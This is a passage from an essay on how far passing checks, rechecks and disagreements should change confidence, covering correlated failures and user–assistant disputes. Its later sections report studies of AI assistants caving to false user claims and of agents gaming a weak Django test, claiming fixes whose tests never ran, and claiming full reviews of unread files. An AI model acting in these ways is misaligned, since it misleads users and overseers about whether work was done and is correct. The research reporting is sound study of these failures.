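But if wrong work that passed once passes again 80% of the time, 80 wrong pieces remain:

576 / (576 + 80) ≈ 0.88

The general formula is

P(correct, given two passes) = c·s₁·s₂ / (c·s₁·s₂ + (1 − c)·f₁·f₂)

where s₂ and f₂ are the second check's pass rates among correct and wrong work that has already passed the first. Someone who assumes independence here will think there is about a 1 in 24 chance that the work is wrong, when the chance is 1 in 8. At 80% each time, it takes seven more passes to add as much as one independent pass would.

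### Programs that fail together

Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to make programs reliable through N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer takes a majority vote on the versions' outputs. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs.

To test this, Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students were not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a program they trusted.

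Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed together. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

About half the faults involved more than one program. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which a program can do by measuring the angle at one of them. If the points are in line, the angle is 180° when that point lies between the others and 0° when it lies at an end. More than one student forgot the 180° case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everybody, and that testing removes the unusual faults and leaves the common ones. If so, the 200 acceptance tests helped make the surviving programs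 fail together.

Eckhardt and Lee, in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of redundant software* (1985), had already modelled such coincident errors. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain the idea in terms of difficulty. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. Two teams working separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this is

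average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If programs failed independently, the probability of a joint failure would be only the first term, so any variation in difficulty across inputs makes joint failures more common. Suppose half of all programs fail on the hardest 1% of inputs and none fail on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs on average. Two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs if their failures were independent, but they actually fail together on 0.25%, a hundred times as many.

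The same model applies to checks, with wrong pieces of work in place of inputs. Of the 400 wrong pieces in the example, suppose 125 contain a subtle error that the check misses 80% of the time, and the other 275 contain errors that it always catches. The check passes 100 of the 400, the original 25%. All 100 have subtle errors, so a second check of the same kind passes 80 of them, even if the second checker doesn't copy the first one's verdict.

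### AI systems that share mistakes

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents from several companies, writing in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

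The most common mistake appeared across companies and languages. The task required finding the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs used the circle that passes through all three. For the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1), the smallest circle has a radius of 1, while the circle through all three has a radius of 5.05.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, but the benefit was very uneven. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, and the other 5,452 averaged about 416 failures each. A group can fail only when at least two members are wrong on the same input, so voting didn't help groups in which two programs had the same fault.

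In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much shared failures reduce the benefit of voting among programs, using twelve models and 224 contest problems. Voting among three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs, this fell to between 24% and 27%, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as those of the largest permitted size.

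Models also share mistakes when they judge work they didn't produce. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right about 92% of the time on average. If their errors were independent, then when one model was wrong, a second would also be wrong about 8% of the time. The measured correlation between their errors, 0.56, implies about 60%.

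When models are wrong, more accurate ones tend to agree on the same wrong answer more often. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, even after allowing for shared developers and designs. On one set of multiple-choice questions in that study, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guesses. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

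Even unanimity can mislead. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent voters of similar accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli summarises the overlap with a standard formula for the equivalent number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

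Here k is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 count as 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation would never raise the total above 2.6. The answer counted as correct in this experiment was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of the sentences. The gap would probably be smaller for questions with definite answers.

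### Choosing the second check

The second check should be good at catching the errors that the first one misses, so f₂ matters more than its overall false-pass rate. Starting from the 85.5% that the first pass gave, and assuming that the second check passes 98% of correct work:

| Wrong work that passed once and passes again | Confidence after both passes |
|---|---|
| 80% | 88% |
| 60% | 91% |
| 25% | 96% |
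| 5% | 99% |

A check that is poor overall can still belong in the bottom row. Testing an order of exactly 100 items is useless for most faulty shop programs, but it is an excellent second check on a discount program that has already passed 300 random orders.

**A different method** usually adds the most confidence, because cases that are hard for one method may be easy for another. When the hard cases differ, the extra term in the formula for joint failures becomes the covariance of the two methods' difficulties, which can be zero or negative. Trying to prove that the sum of two positions fits in an `int` would have immediately exposed the bug in Java's binary search, which more tests with short arrays would never have found. Computing Muller's recurrence with exact fractions reveals an error that another run in double precision would repeat.

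Checking against a different specification helps when someone may have misunderstood the task. If a programmer may have misread a shop's discount rule, whoever writes the second set of tests should ask the shop, not the programmer, what the rule is. Similarly, for a proof, another person can formalize the claim without seeing the first formalization.

Nogueira and colleagues found that using another model is better than asking the same model again, but different models can still make correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, almost the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a much weaker open one was only 0.07.

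An independent check is useful only if it can tell right from wrong, which a coin toss cannot. Adding five of the weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent votes, but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3%.

### When correct work is rare

A check that looks respectable on ordinary work can be almost useless on very hard problems. Suppose only 2% of candidate proofs are correct, and a grader accepts 90% of the correct ones and 14.6% of the wrong ones, the rate measured for GPT-5 on 48 flawed proofs. Of a thousand candidates:

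- 20 are correct, and 18 of them pass.
- 980 are wrong, and about 143 of them pass.

A proof that passes therefore has only about an 11% chance of being correct (18 out of 161). A second pass would raise this to 44% if the two checks were independent, but only to 16% if wrong proofs that passed once passed again 60% of the time. For a single pass to justify 95% confidence, the grader would have to pass only about 0.1% of wrong proofs.

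The check is still useful for deciding which proofs to read. It reduces the number from a thousand to 161, including 18 of the 20 correct ones.

### When someone has selected work for passing

The false-pass rate also changes if people see only the work that passed. Imagine a prover that always finds a valid proof of a true theorem, and the same grader. If the prover makes one attempt, a pass is about six times as likely for a true theorem as for a false one (0.9/0.146). Now let it make ten attempts and publish any that passes. With independent attempts, a false theorem gets at least one pass with probability

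1 − (1 − 0.146)¹⁰ ≈ 0.79

When a prover can retry until a proof passes the check, a true theorem is almost certain to get a published proof. Such a proof is then only about 1.3 times as likely for a true theorem as for a false one, so the reader needs to know how many attempts there were. Overlapping errors help in this case, because a prover that repeats the same detectable mistake ten times gains nothing by retrying.

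Training on a check can have a similar effect. Suppose 90% of a model's errors are obvious and pass 5% of the time, while 10% are well disguised and pass 80% of the time. The false-pass rate is then 12.5%. If training against the check makes half the remaining errors well disguised, the rate rises to 42.5%, even though the check is the same. If 60% of the work is correct and 98% of that passes, confidence that passing work is correct falls from 92% to 78%.

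Training usually also makes more of the work correct, which pushes confidence back up. In this example, the share of correct work would have to rise from 60% to about 84% to keep confidence at 92%. People can measure whether it does, but only with a check that wasn't used in training.

### The ceiling set by the statement

Rechecking a formal proof can't remove a doubt about what the theorem says. Suppose a formal statement has a 90% chance of being faithful to the informal claim, the claim would otherwise be 50% likely, and the chance of a checker error is negligible. If the statement is faithful, the proof establishes the claim. If not, assume that the proof has no bearing on the claim, which stays at 50%:

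0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95

Running four more kernels leaves the ceiling on confidence in the claim at 95%, because every kernel checks the same statement. A reader can raise the ceiling by comparing the statement with the claim. If the reader catches 80% of unfaithful statements and never objects to a faithful one, their approval raises the chance of faithfulness to about 98% and the ceiling to about 99%.

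The 90% has to be the probability that the statement is faithful given that the proof exists. A proof can be evidence that the statement is right, as with the classification of finite simple groups, but it can also be evidence against it. Suppose a faithful statement has a 50% chance of getting a proof, while an unfaithful one always gets one, perhaps because its hypotheses contradict each other. If the chance of faithfulness was 90% before the proof, it falls to 82% afterward, and the ceiling falls to 91%.

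The confidence that passing tests can justify is limited for the same reason. If there is a 10% chance that the programmer misread the shop's discount rule, passing a million tests based on that reading can't reduce that chance.

### Adding tests to a proof

A proof and a set of tests seem ideal to combine because the methods are so different. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated how much confidence the two together give in a claim that a safety system fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand. In their model, the program passes 4,602 random tests and is also proved to meet its specification, but either the specification or the test oracle may be wrong. They assume the worst case, in which a proof against a wrong specification always succeeds and a wrong oracle never reports a failure.

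In one example, the proof alone leaves a 12% chance that the claim is false, and so do the tests alone. With both, the model puts the chance at 4.5%. This is higher than the 1.4% found by multiplying the two, because both checks, though they use different methods, depend on people having understood what the system should do.

Even the 4.5% relies on a favourable assumption. The example gives the specification a 35% chance of being wrong and the oracle a 50% chance, but puts the chance that both are wrong at only 10%. If the two errors were unrelated, it would be 17.5%. Changing only this overlap in the formula gives:

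| Chance that specification and oracle are both wrong | Remaining doubt after proof and tests |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% |
| 17.5% | about 7% |
| 25% | about 9% |

The lower rows are probably more realistic when testers work out the expected answers from the same specification that the proof uses.

Littlewood and Wright also found cases in which a successful proof lowers confidence. In their model, every program passes verification against a wrong specification, but only some programs pass against a right one. With one set of their numbers, a success halves the odds that the specification is right, from 4:1 to 2:1. If a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, the proof also lowers confidence in the tests. Littlewood and Wright leave open whether real experts' beliefs would produce this effect. The effect depends partly on the assumption that a wrong specification never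 hinders a proof, but in practice it often does.

Littlewood and Rushby found a better way to combine the two kinds of evidence when a system has two parts and fails only if both do. Part A is complex, and it fails on a known share pA of demands. Part B is simple enough that it may be "possibly perfect", meaning that it may never fail at all. Let pB be the probability that it is imperfect. Then

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ pA × pB

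Multiplying pA and pB is valid, even though multiplying two failure rates usually isn't. A failure of A suggests that the current input is hard, which makes a failure of B more likely. But whether B is perfect doesn't depend on the input, so once pA and pB are known, a failure of A on one input doesn't change the probability that B is perfect. The formula is conservative because it treats an imperfect B as failing every time A does.

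In a sorting program, for example, the complex part could sort the list, and a short checker could confirm that the output is in order and contains exactly the same items as the input. If the sorter is wrong on one list in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the checker has any fault, the chance of a wrong output getting through on any given list is at most 1 in 100,000.

Assessors don't know pA and pB exactly, and something they have overlooked could affect both parts. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for common causes, making the bound roughly C + PA × PB, where PA and PB are the assessors' estimates. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C in a safety system. With that value, the sorter's bound doubles to 2 × 10⁻⁵. A proof that made the checker ten times less likely to be faulty would reduce the bound only to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, because C would account for nearly all of it. Littlewood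 and Rushby also warn that a proof of correctness doesn't establish perfection in their sense, since the specification may be flawed.

### Which numbers are guesses

People can measure s and f by running a check on work whose correctness they already know. The sample has to resemble the work in dispute and should come from the same author. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, so a rate measured on one model's work may be wrong for another's. For routine tasks, past results also give a reasonable value for c, but there is no such record for a famous open problem, so c is a guess in that case.

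The overlap between two checks is harder to measure, because only wrong work that passed the first check is informative. For GPT-5, there are only seven false passes on which to test a second grader. Even if the second grader rejected all seven, the 95% upper bound on f₂, the rate at which it passes wrong proofs that GPT-5 also passed, would be about 35%.

For a safety system, Littlewood and Rushby think random testing can feasibly establish failure rates down to about one in 10,000 demands, but the values of PB and C come from expert belief. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. Estimating the chance that a formal statement is faithful takes both measurement and judgment. Audits of similar statements provide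 a starting point, but they are weak evidence about a statement that depends on thousands of lines of new definitions.

Trying a range of values is therefore better than settling on one. In the two-check example, if c could be from 0.3 to 0.9 and f₂ from 50% to 90%, confidence after two passes could be from 65% to 99%. Refining the arithmetic won't narrow that range, so someone who needs to be 95% sure should look for a different kind of check.

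### Hume's regress

If these estimates are themselves uncertain, it may seem that the doubts should pile up without end. Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that they should. The argument has two stages:

1. People make mistakes even when they follow infallible rules, so even a demonstration gives only probability.
2. The estimate of how often they make mistakes is also fallible, and so is the estimate of that estimate's reliability, and so on. Each new doubt takes something away from the original belief. A finite amount of confidence cannot survive endless reductions, and the result is "a total extinction of belief and evidence".

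If each review cut confidence by 1%, confidence that started at 100% would fall to 37% after a hundred reviews and below 1% after five hundred. Hume did not think anybody could live with this conclusion. *Scepticism with regard to Reason* quotes the philosopher David Stove, who called the argument "one of the worst arguments ever to impose itself on a man of genius".

The standard reply is that doubting an estimate need not lower it. If someone thinks a proof is 90% likely to be correct, then realises the right figure could just as easily be 85% or 95%, the average is still 90%. Multiplying the doubts together also treats every failure of a check as if it made the claim false. In the example of the formal statement, that would give 0.9 instead of 0.95, because it ignores the chance that the claim is true even though the statement is unfaithful.

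Confidence can keep shrinking forever without approaching zero. If successive reviews multiply it by 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, it never falls below 0.89.

Some recent philosophers have defended Hume against the standard reply. Millican's *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* makes a more basic objection to Hume's argument, that reason does not oblige anyone to keep repeating the review. This seems right for checks. It makes sense to ask how often a grader passes wrong proofs and how good the evidence for that rate is, but another round of questions that brings in no new evidence gives no reason to change the answer.

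The first stage of the argument still holds, since a person or a machine can make a mistake in any check. Part of the second also holds, because an estimate close to certainty can fall much further than it can rise. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure of a result, then realises there is a 10% chance they misunderstood the question, in which case the result is only 50% likely. Their confidence should drop to about 95%. Doubt about whether that 10% should be 8% or 12% changes the final figure by only about one percentage point either way.

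## What a recheck settles when a user and an AI assistant disagree

In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), the philosopher David Christensen asks how confident someone should remain in an answer after learning that an equally reliable person disagrees. In his example, five friends finish a restaurant meal and agree to add a 20% tip and split the total equally. One works out mentally that each share is $43, and another gets $45. The two have equally good records at this kind of arithmetic, and neither is tired or drunk.

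Christensen thinks the two diners should now treat $43 and $45 as about equally likely. If each is right 90% of the time, independently, and they never make the same mistake, they will disagree at 19 meals in 100. The first diner will be right at nine of these, the second at nine, and neither at one. Confidence in $43 should therefore fall from 90% to about 47%.

This is the conciliatory view of peer disagreement. Adam Elga defends a version called the Equal Weight View in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Thomas Kelly has defended the opposing, steadfast view. He argues that if the first diner did the sum correctly, the friend's answer of $45 is a sign that the friend made a mistake, so the two are no longer equally credible.

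Christensen replies that the disagreement is just as much a sign that the first diner made a mistake. If two equally good watches show 4:10 and 4:20, wearing one of them is no reason to trust it more. His *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* turns this into a requirement called Independence, which says that people deciding how much weight to give someone's opinion on a question should not rely on their own reasoning about that question. Otherwise anyone could dismiss a room full of experts on the grounds that their conclusion is false.

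Kelly's main objection to splitting the difference is that it seems to throw evidence away. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance that some claim is true. One person correctly says 20% and another says 80%. If they split the difference, both end at 50%, although only one of them made a mistake. Christensen answers that moving to 50% is the right response to the disagreement alone. The person who said 80% also misread the original evidence and still needs to correct that mistake.

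The two views differ much less after a careful recheck. Suppose the first diner redoes the sum on paper and with a calculator, several times, and always gets $43. The friend claims to have done the same and still gets $45. Most people on both sides think the first diner can stay confident. A steadfast philosopher can say that the calculation shows the friend is wrong. Christensen says instead that two people using such reliable methods would almost never disagree, so something odd has happened, such as a joke. The first diner knows that they themselves aren't joking, but can't be as sure about the friend. The first diner could have reasoned this way before seeing the bill, so the reasoning doesn't violate Independence.

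### When the recheck covers only part of the dispute

Suppose the bill is $178. Adding a 20% tip and dividing by five gives $42.72, which rounds up to $43, and anyone can confirm that with a calculator. But if the friend remembers agreeing on a 25% tip, the share is $44.50, which rounds up to $45. Both calculations are correct, so redoing them won't show which tip the diners agreed on.

Most rechecks of code and informal proofs are partial in this way, and they also pass some wrong work. Suppose a calculator confirms 99% of correct answers and 0.1% of wrong ones, while a test suite passes 98% of correct programs and 25% of wrong ones. This is what a pass does, with and without a disagreement:

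| | Before the recheck | After the calculator agrees | After the tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody disagrees | 90% | 99.99% | 97% |
| An equally reliable person disagrees | 50% | 99.9% | 80% |

The disagreement hardly matters after a recheck with the calculator, but it still makes a difference of 17 percentage points after a recheck with the tests. The tests therefore don't refute the other person's doubt.

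A user and an AI assistant rarely have the same skills and information. The assistant is usually better at long multiplication, but the user knows what the program is for and may have seen it fail. When a user says something is wrong, the assistant should find out what the user has seen before deciding how much weight to give the objection.

### What would resolve the dispute

| The disagreement is about | What would resolve it |
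|---|---|
| Whether the code fails | An input on which it fails, with the actual and expected outputs |
| What the code is supposed to do | The user's decision |
| Whether a proof has a gap | The exact step, then a proof of it or a counterexample |
| Whether a number is right | An agreed precision and tolerance, then a calculation |

The user has the final say about intended behaviour, but not about what the code does. A shop owner can decide that a discount starts at 100 items. If the owner also says that the program already gives it at 100, someone can check by running the program on an order of 100 items.

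Saying "I don't find this convincing" about a proof gives the other side little to work with. Suppose a step relies on n² + n + 41 being prime for every whole number n. It is prime for every n from 0 to 39, so trying a few small values would not expose the error. But at n = 40 it equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41. This counterexample refutes the step, though the theorem may still be true. If nobody can find a proof or a counterexample for a step, neither side should call it settled.

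A dispute about a number can turn out to be about which calculation was intended. For example, an invoice lists three items at $1.06 each, with 10% tax. Rounding the tax on each item to the nearest cent gives 33 cents of tax in total, while rounding once at the end gives 32. Calculating to more decimal places won't resolve this, because the user and the assistant have to agree on when to round.

### A dispute over a date-parsing function

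Suppose a user asks an assistant for a function that reads the dates on booking forms, such as 25/12/2026. The assistant writes the function and 20 tests, all of which pass. If 70% of such functions are correct and the tests have the pass rates above, the assistant should be about 90% confident that this one is correct.

The user then says the function is wrong but gives no example. If users complain about half of the faulty functions they receive and a tenth of the correct ones, this complaint divides the odds that the function is correct by five, and confidence falls to 65%. Rerunning the same 20 tests would not change that figure.

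At this point the assistant should say that it reran the 20 tests and they passed, but that every test date falls on the 13th or later, so it hasn't tested days that could be mistaken for months. It also doesn't know whether the day or the month comes first on the forms. It should ask the user for a date that went wrong. It has no reason yet to apologise for a bug or rewrite the function.

The user replies that the function returned 4 March for 03/04/2026, and that the forms put the day first. The assistant runs the same input and also gets 4 March, because the function treats the first number as the month unless it is greater than 12. The run shows what the code does and the user has said what it should do, so the only remaining doubt is whether the user is mistaken about the forms.

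The function gets 132 dates wrong in an ordinary year, or 36% of them. A test of twenty random dates would miss the bug only about once in 8,000 attempts. The original tests missed it because somebody had picked dates that can be read only one way.

After fixing the function, the assistant can test all 36,525 dates from 2000 to 2099. If the expected answers are right, the test settles whether the function reads valid dates from those years in that format. The test doesn't cover blank fields or two-digit years. If there is a 5% chance that the forms contain something the function mishandles, the assistant should be 95% confident in the function as a whole and should name the cases it hasn't tested.

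| What has happened | Confidence that the function is correct |
|---|---|
| The 20 tests pass | 90% |
| The user objects without an example | 65% |
| The same 20 tests pass again | 65% |
| The assistant reproduces the user's failing date | about 1% |
| The repaired function passes on 36,525 dates | 95% |

Suppose the user had instead complained that the function rejects 31/04/2026. April has only 30 days, so the function is right to reject that date, and confidence in the function should go back up to about 90%.

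### Assistants that give in

AI assistants often go along with a user's mistake, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, tested this with 504 false theorems. They had a model alter problems from 2025 mathematics competitions to make them false but plausible, and a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reviewed the results. For example, the task of finding all functions that satisfy a certain equation became the task of proving that a nonzero one exists, when none does.

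GPT-5 tried to prove the false statement in 29.0% of cases, the lowest rate of the ten models tested, and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 70.2%. The rate was much higher on harder problems. On the proof problems, GPT-5's rate was 21.5% when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it couldn't. Most models also did worse when the conversation made it look as if they had proposed the false theorem themselves.

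Telling DeepSeek to check a statement before proving it cut its rate of producing "proofs" of false statements by 34.1 percentage points. Asking models how confident they were helped very little. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but an assistant asked to prove a false statement might still produce a supposed proof.

Other experiments measure how often models change an answer when a user challenges it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models reversed their answers about 46% of the time when asked "are you sure?". *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports rates of only 4% to 11% for that question, but 15% to 34% when the user asserted something false.

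Changing an answer can correct an error or introduce one, so the direction of the change matters. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models changed about 42% of their right answers to wrong ones after pushback, but corrected only about 13% of their wrong answers. If such a model is initially right 80% of the time and the user challenges every answer, its accuracy falls to about 49%. *Not One Belief* (2026) similarly found that challenges with no content make models abandon correct answers without correcting wrong ones.

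Larger models vary more in how they respond to pushback. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations with and without a line of pushback. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually reworked the problem when challenged. The share of its replies with visible calculations rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% under most polite challenges, and roughly nine in ten of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing work, and when a user stated the opposite opinion, it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. Both models ran with extended reasoning turned off, which probably worsened the results.

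A written derivation can also make a model less likely to correct a mistake. When Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet a derivation with one corrupted step, it abandoned the wrong answer less often than when it saw the answer alone. It still corrected the faulty derivation in 57% of replies to one kind of challenge and 38% of replies to another, and abandoned the sound derivation in only 6% and 4%.

Training a model to stand firm can make it ignore good evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to keep correct answers under pressure. On one set of questions, this training made a Llama model yield to unsupported objections 33 percentage points less often, but also made it about 50 points less likely to correct a wrong answer when given evidence. Even before the training, all four models updated less often when the same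 evidence was presented as the user's opinion instead of a reference note. An assistant with this bias might give a failing input less weight because a user reported it, even though anyone can run the input to check whether it fails.

An assistant that gives in to a user's objection can damage correct code. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection* (2026) found that misleading prompts changed up to 72% of models' verdicts on whether unchanged code showed signs of poor design. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests agents that damage correct work after a false accusation, and *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) describes agents that keep editing when no change is needed. Each edit can look reasonable, so the user may not notice that the code is getting worse. Asking another model to review the code may not help, since *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often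 judge correct code to be faulty.

### Assistants that claim too much

An assistant can also stick to its answer for a bad reason, such as a passing test that doesn't cover the user's complaint. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) gives an example from the web framework Django. Programs often hold text briefly before displaying it, and "flushing" sends it immediately. The `flush()` command in Django's output wrapper did nothing, and the task was to make it work.

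The model Qwen3-Coder-30B left `flush()` broken and made the wrapper flush every time it wrote text. The patch passed the official test because that test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes more text, and then checks only whether a flush happened at some point. Gao exposed the fault by clearing the record of earlier flushes just before calling `flush()`. The patch also crashed on outputs that accept text but have no flush command, which had worked before the patch.

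In another case, an agent claimed to have fixed a bug although neither of its two tests had run. Its edit had broken a function that the test program needed to start. The agent should have reported the result as unknown.

Agents' accounts of their own work are often wrong too. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sets of files to review, including a collection of mathematical proofs. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one line unique to that file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap.

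Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the errors the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed more, 76.8%, but their users knew that more checking was needed. Smyth and colleagues designed the five tasks to require long, thorough reviews, so these rates would probably be lower on shorter tasks.

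*Evaluating LLM Agents on Automated Software Analysis Tasks* (2026) found one agent that reported success on 100% of its tasks when manual checks confirmed only 57%. In Christensen's argument about careful rechecks, the diner knows that they really redid the sum, but a user who reads "I checked this carefully" doesn't know whether the assistant did. The user should therefore ask for the command the assistant ran and its output.

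### Hedging, self-checks and testimony

A qualification is useful when it identifies what the assistant didn't check. If the assistant says "I tested no dates before the 13th", the user knows which dates to try next. A general warning that the answer may be wrong is useless if it comes with every answer, because it doesn't help the user distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Some answers, such as 17 × 23 = 391, need no qualification.

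Another objection is that a model's recheck of its own work is not independent. Christensen makes a similar point about people. If you calculate $43 and a friend gets the same answer, you should become more confident in it, but remembering that you got $43 yourself should not add to your confidence. Someone who may have taken a drug that impairs their algebra without their noticing can't rule out the impairment just because their algebra seems fine to them.

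A self-check can catch careless mistakes. In *BrokenMath*, repeated self-verification reduced the share of false theorems that two Qwen models tried to prove by 7.6 and 12.5 percentage points, though the smaller model still tried to prove 43.1% of them. Where possible, the assistant should use a check whose result doesn't depend on its opinion, such as running the program or checking a formal proof with Lean's kernel. If it can only reread its work, it should tell the user that.

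A harder problem is that many users can't follow the check. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a claim because Lean has verified it is "basically an appeal to authority". Friedman believes such claims, but holds that mathematicians don't know a result until they have studied it and convinced themselves. For example, a person can see why a straight line can't cross a circle at three points by trying and failing to picture it, an experience that a Lean certificate doesn't provide.

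*Asking the Right Question* (2026) points out that a person need only check the theorem's short, readable statement, but someone who can't read Lean has to ask another person to do even that. Friedman is correct that this is testimony and doesn't provide understanding. Testimony can still be a good reason to believe something when its source has a known record of being right, which is also why people rely on calculators. If the user and the assistant disagree only about whether a theorem is true, the user can reasonably accept the testimony without understanding the proof.

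Testimony is weaker evidence when it comes only from the assistant whose work is in dispute, so the user can ask for evidence they can check themselves. A user who can't read the date-parsing function can still type in 03/04/2026 and look at the result. They can also ask a mathematician with no stake in the outcome to read the disputed step of a proof they can't follow.

### When to stop checking

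Another check is worth its cost if the errors it would catch are expensive enough. Let c be the current confidence that the work is correct, f₂ the chance that the next check passes the work if it is wrong, and L the loss from using wrong work. Ignoring false alarms, the check is worth up to

(1 − c)(1 − f₂)L

For the repaired date function, c is 95%. If the next check would miss 40% of the remaining errors, it has a 3% chance of finding one. If a wrong date would cost $100, the check is worth $3, and the user should probably start using the function. If a wrong date would cost $50,000, the check is worth $1,500. The loss also depends on whether anyone can undo the mistake. A user who can correct a booking later needs less checking than one about to delete the original forms.

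When the stakes are high, more argument between the same two parties is a poor substitute for new evidence. Christensen imagines a doctor who is 65% confident in a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, while an equally qualified colleague with the same evidence is only 35% confident. Christensen thinks it would be wrong to prescribe the treatment based on the 65% figure while admitting that the colleague's figure is just as well supported. If there is time, they should run another test on the patient.
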